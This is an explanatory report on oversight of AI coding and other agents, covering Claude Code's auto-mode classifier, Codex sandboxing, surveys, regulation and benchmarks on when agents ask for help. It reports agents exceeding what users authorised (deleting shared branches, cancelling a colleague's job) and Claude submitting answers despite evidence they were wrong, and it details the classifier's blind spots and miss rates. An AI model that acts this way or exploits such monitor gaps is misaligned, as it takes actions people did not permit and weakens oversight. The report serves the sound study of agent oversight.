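Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops for user input in several ways. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can approve once, refuse, or write a rule that allows similar commands in future. In plan mode, Claude reads the project and proposes a plan, then starts editing only after the user approves. Claude also has a tool for asking the user a clarifying question, which shows a few suggested answers and space to write another. The model receives the answer in the same way as any other tool result.

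Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so even careful readers would approve most of them. Still, Anthropic suspects that many people approve them by reflex. Many users have removed the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules to allow shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command.

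### How auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a check by another model. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen a different default. It was still optional on the Enterprise plan then. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

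Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the checking model, or classifier, reviews. The table combines this information with rules Anthropic added later.

| Action or event | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Claude goes ahead |
| Editing a file inside the project | Claude goes ahead, since version control lets the user review the change |
| Action covered by a narrow rule the user wrote, such as running a code formatter | Claude goes ahead |
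| Other shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes outside the project | The classifier allows or blocks the action |
| Sending code or secrets to an outside destination | The classifier is designed never to approve this, so the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally |
| Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session | Claude Code returns to manual approval |

Auto mode ignores rules that allow Claude to run almost any command, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

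The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. The second runs only if the first blocks the action, and checks the action again by reasoning step by step. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced that to 0.4%. But the second stage also increased the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere between about 10% and 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

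Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but withholds Claude's explanations and tool results. This prevents Claude's explanations from leading the classifier to approve a dangerous step, and keeps out any hostile instructions planted in a web page. But the classifier also can't trace where a detail came from. If Claude tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether Claude found it in a list or made it up.

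The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, not just whether it would help with the task. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

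In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The separate record of permissions that Tang and colleagues propose would avoid such inferences. Auto mode needs fewer questions, but it relies on a model to interpret loose wording correctly.

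A block does not usually stop the work. Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without getting around the restriction. It can also ask the user for permission. If Claude Code runs without a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so the program ends the session when it reaches the limit of three or twenty blocks.

False alarms alone should rarely trigger those limits. At an error rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach twenty wrong blocks. Three wrong blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent, but they may not be, since Claude may retry a harmless action in several similar forms. A return to manual approval is therefore a fairly good sign that something needs a person's attention. However, the user who then sees the prompts may have been away for hours and will have to work out what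 Claude was trying to do.

Claude can also delegate work to other agents, which creates another problem with consent. To the second agent, Claude's instructions look like a user's request, so everything in them seems authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when Claude hands it over, while the user's original words are still available. When the second agent finishes, the classifier also checks its actions, in case something the agent read misled it. If this check finds a problem, the classifier attaches a warning to the results but does not discard them.

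In the migration, auto mode would probably block the agent from deleting the old records unless the owner had clearly asked for it. It would probably not stop the agent from copying the "credit" column to the wrong place, because the owner asked for the records to be copied and the command does not look destructive. Auto mode guards against dangerous and unauthorised actions, so somebody still has to check whether the authorised actions are correct.

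Customers also set some limits of their own. In Vorwerck's account, Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews each of Claude's comments on colleagues' work before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the health company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks every tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Anthropic chose to interview these satisfied customers, so they don't show how most users behave. But messages to colleagues and changes to live systems are hard to undo, and Anthropic also recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

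### A different boundary in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a command can change and whether it can reach the internet. Commands can run freely inside the sandbox, and Codex asks for approval when a command needs to go beyond those limits. In Auto-review mode, a model reviews these requests in place of the user. Full Access mode removes the restrictions.

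A sandbox's boundary is more predictable than a classifier's judgement because it doesn't depend on interpreting the user's words. However, a sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, so it may allow a command that discards a day's unsaved changes in the project folder. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier checks whether a project has unsaved changes before it allows a command that could discard them. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, but Anthropic considers it laborious because users must configure each new capability and many tasks need the internet.

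One test compared the two products, but its results are weak evidence of which design is better. Anthropic hired the firm Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material the agents would read. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, carried out the attack in 19.03% of attempts with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review. No attack worked on Claude models in auto mode, but even without permission checks, attacks on the latest Claude models worked in only 0.09% of attempts, so most of the difference between the products probably comes from the models. OpenAI has also released a new version of Auto-review since the test.

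### What builders report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on deployed systems other than coding agents. The researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed builders online between April and November 2025. The systems came from 26 fields, with finance, technology and corporate services the most common.

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues received 306 valid survey responses from people who build agents. Only 86 respondents described a system in use or in a pilot, and the main results cover these 86. Accounts of the survey cite either number, and some confuse the two groups. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption due to reliability* (2025), for example, describes it as a survey of "over 300 teams who actually have agents in production".

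All questions were optional, so the best-known results come from even smaller groups. The ranges in this table are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the reported shares as if the respondents were a random sample.

| Reported practice | Share | Systems with an answer | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 | 56–79% |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 | 57–86% |

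Many respondents came through the researchers' professional networks, so the sample was not random and the real uncertainty is larger. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also report the first result inconsistently, as "at most 10" steps in the summary and "fewer than 10" in the main text.

The 74% figure shows how many systems use human evaluation, but the summary describes these systems as depending "primarily" on it. The figure doesn't show that, because respondents could choose several methods. 52% said they used a language model to judge the output, and about four in ten combined this with human evaluation.

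An agent that answers a customer in four steps and then waits for the next message may count as meeting a ten-step limit, so the limit doesn't necessarily mean that a person checks the agent's work after the tenth step. The interviews give a better idea of why builders keep runs short. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but cannot change the order.

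Teams also limit what an agent can do without a person. One agent investigates software faults and writes reports, but cannot change the live system. Another recommends repairs, which engineers carry out. The only agent in the interviews that explored freely did so in a sandbox, where automatic tests checked its changes before they reached the live system. Pan and colleagues found that customer-facing agents tend to have the tightest restrictions, including required approval at critical steps.

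Two teams, including the one that built the insurance agent, use a check similar to one that Kiyani and colleagues proposed. A language model scores its confidence in each response, and people review the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores.

The models in these systems are now well over a year old. Most teams that named their models used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3. More capable models may have made longer runs practical since then. But Pan and colleagues found that teams limited their agents partly because they lacked good tests for tasks such as insurance claims, and a better model does not remove that difficulty. In such tasks, an error may come to light only when a payment fails.

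### Fewer plans to remove human review

More recent surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat asked whether companies let changes reach live systems based on automated tests, without a person's approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among respondents at companies with autonomous agents, the share whose companies allowed this or planned to fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed it for certain low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were working towards it. The share who expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

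The July and August samples are only roughly comparable. VentureBeat surveyed different people each month, all of them readers or panel members who chose to take part. It had 140 respondents in August and, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), 108 in July. In August, 53% of respondents had the final say over AI purchases, compared with 44% in July.

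The larger share of purchasing decision-makers in August can't explain the fall. They were more willing than other respondents to remove human review in both months, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. Their own support for removing it fell from 88% to 61%. An overall drop of 19 points would be unlikely to occur by chance in random samples of this size, but these samples were not random, and each month's survey may have attracted a different kind of company.

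VentureBeat's June survey, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), gives another reason for caution. It found that two-thirds of 157 companies allowed or planned such changes. That percentage may not be directly comparable, because it may include companies without autonomous agents. If it is comparable, the figure rose by about eight points and then fell by 19 within two months. Company policies seldom change that fast, so July's figure may have been unusually high.

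Respondents had grounds to distrust automated tests. In August, 61% of those whose companies test agents before release said at least one AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year. The survey did not establish whether such failures led them to keep human review.

### What official rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category based mainly on a system's purpose. An ordinary coding agent usually wouldn't qualify, but the HR agent in Microsoft's catalogue of failures probably would, because the category includes AI that makes decisions about dismissing employees.

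Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. Oversight measures should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

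Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. In most such cases, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

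Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and, unlike Article 14, deals specifically with agents. It asks organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions. It suggests placing them before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and when an agent behaves unusually. It also recommends training the people who give approval and regularly checking whether their oversight still works.

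### Whether rules should require approval

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic argues against requiring a particular form of oversight, such as having a person approve every action. It expects such requirements to slow people down without necessarily making agents safer, and wants regulators to consider whether people can monitor an agent and step in when it matters.

Neither the EU nor Singapore asks for approval of every action, so Anthropic's objection applies to a stricter rule than either has adopted, though it is a strong objection to that rule. Under the simple rule for asking, reading a file has a loss L close to zero, so a prompt about it is almost never worth the interruption. Hundreds of such prompts would also make the operator less attentive, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests.

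But Anthropic sells a product that becomes more useful as it interrupts people less, and its alternative to compulsory approval is hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a company has a record of approvals much more easily than whether an operator who glances at four parallel sessions is really able to step in. A supporter of compulsory approval could also argue that a record at least identifies who was responsible, but an employee who approves 300 commands a day may take the blame for a mistake they had no realistic chance of noticing.

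A requirement limited to irreversible actions avoids most of these problems, because such actions are rare in Anthropic's data. Singapore's suggested checkpoints are close to such a requirement.

Auto mode would not always meet such a requirement. The classifier can allow an irreversible action if it classifies the action as already authorised by the user, perhaps hours earlier and in general terms. Regulators would have to decide whether consent given in advance is enough. If an owner writes "delete the old customer table once the copy is complete", another prompt adds little beyond a chance to check the copy. But an owner who writes "clean up the old system" may only learn from the prompt that the agent is about to delete anything.

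## Benchmark experiments: do agents ask when they lack information?

Products such as Claude Code give agents a tool for asking clarification questions. Researchers test whether agents ask when they should by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. They take a task that agents can solve and remove a fact the agent needs, or add an instruction that contradicts another. They also give the agent a way to ask, usually with another language model playing the person who answers. If an agent solves the original task but fails the altered one, the missing information is the likely reason.

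The final result alone is a poor measure of an agent's judgement, because an agent that correctly guesses a missing date format scores the same as one that asks for it. Some benchmarks therefore also score the questions agents ask.

### How HiL-Bench hides information

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that the data company Scale AI released in April 2026. Half of its 300 tasks are software problems from real code projects. In the other half, the agent has to turn an English question into SQL, a language for querying databases.

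Annotators put three to five blockers into each task, 1,131 in total, of three types:

- *Missing information* (42%): a question asks about "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but nothing defines how many seconds count as quick.
- *Ambiguous requests* (36%): a question covers "countries in the Middle East", and people disagree about which countries belong.
- *Contradictory information* (22%): a question asks for statistics on northern California schools but names schools in southern California.

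Trinh and colleagues keep the answers in a hidden list. They reject any blocker that an agent could resolve by searching the files or guessing a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. They keep a task only if models without the asking tool pass it at most 5% of the time. At least one model must also pass it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers. An agent can therefore rarely pass without asking about every blocker.

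The agent sends its questions to Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model that compares each one with the hidden list. If the question targets a blocker, the agent receives the answer, and otherwise it receives "irrelevant question". A question that covers several blockers gets only one answer, and a very broad question gets none. In a check against human labels, Llama rejected about 9% of valid questions, so agents' scores may be slightly too low.

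Most blockers appear only as the work proceeds. For example, an agent has to look through the racing database before it can tell that "quick" has no definition there. To test this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the asking tool, but no access to the databases. It asked questions about 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore. An agent that asked all its questions before starting work would miss most of the blockers, and so would one that wrote a plan without exploring first.

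### Scoring the questions

HiL-Bench scores questions with two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers the agent asks about. Ask-F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers and the agent asks 50 questions, four of which each target a different blocker. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

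Unlike the simple rule for when asking is worthwhile, Ask-F1 treats every question as equally burdensome and every blocker as equally important. If the operator spends 30 seconds on each of the 50 questions, they take 25 minutes in total. If each of the four blockers would otherwise have caused an hour of repairs, the questions were well worth asking, but Ask-F1 is still 14.5%.

### Results in April 2026

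Trinh and colleagues gave each model three attempts at every task and counted the task as passed if any attempt succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed with asking tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
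| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. Its text gives slightly different best scores, 38% for database tasks and 12% for software.

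The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average, although a task has nearly four blockers. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but most of them did not address a blocker. Claude asked 4.7 questions per software task, and only about a quarter of them addressed one.

The pass rates understate the models' judgement, because an agent that resolves three blockers out of four still fails. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers, it would ask about all four in 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts on 36% of tasks. That is close to its actual pass rate of 39% on database tasks. In an office, asking about three blockers out of four would save a good deal of rework, so recall is probably the fairer measure.

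Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. GPT-5.4 often failed without any sign of doubt. For example, when asked to find mentorship badges, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. Claude sometimes recognised the problem but carried on anyway. In 8 of 20 database failures that the classifier attributed to pursuing the wrong objective, Claude submitted an answer despite having evidence that it was wrong, even though it could have asked. Eight runs are too few to estimate how common this is.

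### Newer models ask better

Scores have risen a lot since April. The table shows selected results from the public leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026. The scores appear to be pass rates across all 300 tasks when agents had the asking tool.

| Model | Score, December 2026 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67% | ±4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33% | ±4.38 |
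| Grok 4.7 | 76.00% | ±4.48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32% | ±5.19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.00% | ±5.31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.00% | ±5.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33% | ±5.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.67% | ±3.87 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.33% | ±2.94 |

These leaderboard scores are not comparable with the paper's. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper's combined results, so the testing has probably changed. The leaderboard gap between old and new models is far too large to be chance. The top three models can't be ranked because their scores are too close.

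Weak coding alone can't explain the newer models' remaining failures on HiL-Bench. On Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the fully specified tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer version of the collection behind HiL-Bench's software tasks, but scores 57% on HiL-Bench. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the software around the model differ, but failure to ask for missing information could account for much of the 42-point gap.

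The combined pass rate rose from 9% for GPT-5.4 to 29% for GPT-5.5. A pass rate doesn't show whether a model asks better questions or just more of them, but the paper also reports figures on the questions these two models asked. GPT-5.5 asked about 53% of all blockers, up from 25% for GPT-5.4, while precision, the share of questions that addressed a real blocker, stayed at 53%.

Some of the later gains may come from training on similar tasks. Scale has published 200 of the 300 tasks, and its researchers showed that models can learn to ask.

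### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives numerical rewards for its actions. Each question that targeted a blocker earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also earned points equal to the share of blockers it had asked about, so asking about two out of four added 0.5.

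Scale AI trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 unseen tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and pass rates all rose, even though the reward never depended on solving the task. The version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, which Scale AI calls its most important finding.

This is good evidence that training can improve how models ask for information, but weaker evidence that they learn when to ask in general. Both sets of tasks have the same kinds of blockers and the same simulated person. Every task also has at least three blockers, so a model could learn to expect them everywhere, and it gets no training in working without asking questions when the instructions are complete.

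The reward also sets an implicit threshold for asking. With 3.8 blockers per task, a question that finds a new blocker adds about 0.56 points in total, and one that doesn't subtracts 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has at least a 15% chance of finding a new blocker, whether it concerns a column heading or the deletion of a table. To make an agent take account of the stakes, a developer would need to vary the rewards.

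### When the answer arrives

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They removed one piece of information from the instructions, turned off the tool agents use to ask questions, and sent the missing piece later in a message, such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON."

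The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, measured against the number of actions the same model needed when it had full instructions. The study, published in May 2026, covered 84 altered tasks and more than 6,000 runs with four models. It distinguished four kinds of missing information:

- a *goal*, meaning what the agent should produce
- a *constraint*, such as a rule or threshold
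- an *input*, such as which data to use
- *context*, meaning background knowledge of the field

The table shows pass rates for short tasks with online tools (MCP-Atlas) and for software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro). The rates again count the best of three attempts. A case is one task with one model.

| Missing | Tasks | Cases | Told at start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
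| Goal | Online tools | 18 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Constraint | Online tools | 23 | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Input | Online tools | 28 | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Context | Online tools | 5 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Goal | Software | 21 | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Constraint | Software | 31 | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
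| Input | Software | 24 | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Context | Software | 12 | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 75% |

In the tool tasks, agents that were told the goal 10% of the way through did about as well as those that knew it from the start. For agents told at 30%, most of the benefit was gone. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came at the first or second action and the 30% point only a few actions later. The benefit of supplying missing inputs fell more gradually with delay. The constraint tasks can't be used to measure the effect of timing because agents did no better on them with full instructions.

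Gulati and colleagues' software results contradict the claim in their summary that any answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Agents that learned the goal at 90% still passed 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it, and late constraints and inputs helped too. Late answers may have stayed so useful because code is easy to rewrite. But some of the software tasks took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes delay look less harmful than it is. Results fell clearly below the "never told" figure only for inputs in the tool tasks, by about two cases out of 28.

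The samples are too small to draw conclusions about context. In software, agents without the background information even did better than agents that had it from the start, almost certainly by chance.

A third set of tasks, simulated office work, was so hard that agents seldom succeeded even with full instructions. When an answer came 90% of the way through one of these tasks, up to 22% of the agent's earlier actions had been unnecessary.

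HiL-Bench seems to support asking questions later, because its agents had to explore before they could find what information was missing. The two findings are compatible if the agent first reads without changing anything, then asks about the goal before it starts to build.

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of office tasks in which agents could choose to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude, which is late for a question about the goal. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every task lacked some information, even if the agent did not always need it. Claude asked less often but succeeded in 11% of sessions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2, although other differences between the models may explain this.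 All of these models are about a year old.

### Questions that miss the gap

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on requests written in the style of different users. The 74 web tasks, such as comparing products or sending a job offer, originally had complete instructions. A language model played 44 invented users, including retirees and busy managers, and rewrote the requests as those users might put them. The rewritten requests often left out requirements or added new ones. The agent could ask the simulated user up to five questions.

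Across nine models, agents met 69% of requirements when they received the original instructions and 44% when they received a user's version of them. They seldom asked about what was missing. GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases where a simulated user wanted information, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven models asked in more than 5%. The models asked more often before actions such as sending or booking, mainly to confirm a step when the user had requested a review.

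Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. The number of questions an agent asks would therefore be a poor measure of how well it obtains missing requirements.

Asking more questions would not have fixed most of the failures either. Li and colleagues examined 1,230 cases in which a model did worse with the user's version than with the original. In 60%, the agent tried to meet a requirement the user had mentioned but got it wrong. In 17%, it lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. In another 11%, the agent stopped for a review at the user's request, and the automatic check wrongly marked this as a failure because the task was unfinished.

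Li and colleagues also required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before it acted. With users' versions of the requests, its score moved from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the original instructions for actions, its score fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated users sometimes answered with new constraints that made the task impossible to complete. This drop is based on 36 tasks, five of which went from pass to fail and one from fail to pass. Still, it illustrates the risk that an answer will lead an agent away from a correct guess. Requiring every agent to ask a question first would be a poor way to fix agents that ask too little.

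### Successes by guesswork

An agent can also get the right result without finding out what the user meant. *EGOUSEBENCH* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shop or look for tutorials online while receiving video from a user's smart glasses. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one object in view. If the agent asked which one the user meant, it received a reply that identified the object.

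None of the six models in the main comparison asked in more than 2 of the 28 tasks, whether it received the video in advance or during the task. Chen and colleagues reviewed all 78 successful live-video runs by four of the models. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while the request could still be read in at least two ways. It had a user's reply to guide its choice in only three.

The four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs (70%), so they often guessed well. If 70% of guesses are right and a reply always prevents the error, asking is worthwhile when a wrong choice does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as the interruption. Putting the wrong bowl in a shopping cart may not do that much harm, but paying for it probably would. Chen and colleagues score only the final state of the website, so both errors count the same in their success rate.

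How often an agent asks questions can vary between sets of tasks, so results from one set are weak evidence that a model is reluctant to ask. In the main set of tasks with live video, Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in only 1 of 28. In a separate set of longer tasks, which also included changes to the request or the scene, it obtained a reply in 26 of 68 tasks with an unclear reference.

### Asking for permission

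Most of these tests concern missing facts, but agents also need to recognise when they lack permission. *DelegationBench* (October 2026) distinguishes between acting, asking for permission, asking for information and refusing. The scenarios in each of its 48 matched pairs differ in one factor, such as the stakes or whether the action is reversible.

Ten models were between 97.3% and 100% accurate at following explicit rules about what they could do on their own. They made more mistakes when the limits of their authority were ambiguous. An operator who writes "never delete customer records without asking me" can therefore expect better behaviour than one who relies on the agent to work out what it may do.

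The wording of the agent's question also matters. A plain "yes" settled simple permission questions 97.5% of the time, but was far less reliable when a question asked about several things at once. If an agent asks "May I delete the old records, and should I keep the invoices?", a "yes" could authorise more than the owner intended.

### What a simulated person leaves out

The simulated person in HiL-Bench knows every answer, replies at once and never tires, so the benchmark can't measure how often a real operator would be away, give a wrong answer or start to ignore the questions. Scale Labs' *The Cost of Reliable AI* accounts for some of these problems by adding a charge for every case an agent sends to a human reviewer and limiting the reliability that review can achieve to 90%.

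Simulated users with more freedom make other errors. In PersonaCUABench, 78% of their answers added details missing from the task, and 9% conflicted with it. One agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent passed without asking anything when it was given the original request.

Li and colleagues also had two people rate the agents' work on a five-point scale. Each person gave the same rating as the simulated user only about 37% of the time, but was within one point in nearly 80% of cases. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers replaced simulated customers with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite, and gave more complete information at the start than the people did. Agents may therefore have more to ask real customers than tests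 with simulated ones suggest.

HiL-Bench tasks are also designed to require asking, so the results can't show how often gaps arise in ordinary work or how often agents ask people unnecessarily. Usage logs are better evidence of how often agents ask in practice. The benchmark's blockers also leave out some common problems. The misread "credit" column in the database migration would not qualify, because an agent could find its meaning in the old invoicing code. A decision that the owner has not yet made would not qualify either, because each blocker needs a single correct answer on file.

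In all four benchmarks with a simulated person, the agent has only one person to ask, so they can't show whether an agent in the migration would ask the bookkeeper rather than the IT colleague.

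## Experiments with people: do reviewers catch an agent's errors?

Researchers measure how much protection real reviewers give by showing people an agent's work with a known error in it and counting how many notice. Benchmarks with simulated people can't measure this. In the simple rule for asking, r is the chance that a stop prevents the loss, and these experiments estimate it.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

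Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

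The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they get more of them. Under the simple rule, if a prompt takes five seconds and the agent is right nine times in ten, an early prompt is worthwhile if a wrong action would waste at least about 5 minutes, while a late one is worthwhile only if it would waste at least about 17.

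Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers got that far or how it chose when the dangerous command would appear.

The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Someone who thinks of a test environment as disposable has little reason to refuse a command that wipes it, and a developer whose own files were at stake would probably check the command more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. And a developer who has approved the same tool's requests for months may approve them more out of habit than a tester does in a single session.

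Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It gives no false alarm rate for this study, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. This is less of a concern for the classifier, which wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test. It is unclear how many of the testers' 143 refusals came from recognising the danger. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers did the same, then after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

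These doubts are unlikely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of what a developer would catch in a familiar project.

### Approval rates and harm in real use

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in real use is weaker evidence of inattention than the tester study, because most real prompts are probably harmless. Every tester in the study saw a command they should have refused.

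The 39% rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous. People may reject a plan because it contains an error, because they prefer another approach or because reading it changed what they want. Rejection is also the normal way to ask for a revision. The rate shows that many people use plan approval to steer the agent, but it doesn't measure how many faulty plans they approve.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

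Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 out of 10 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The share was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

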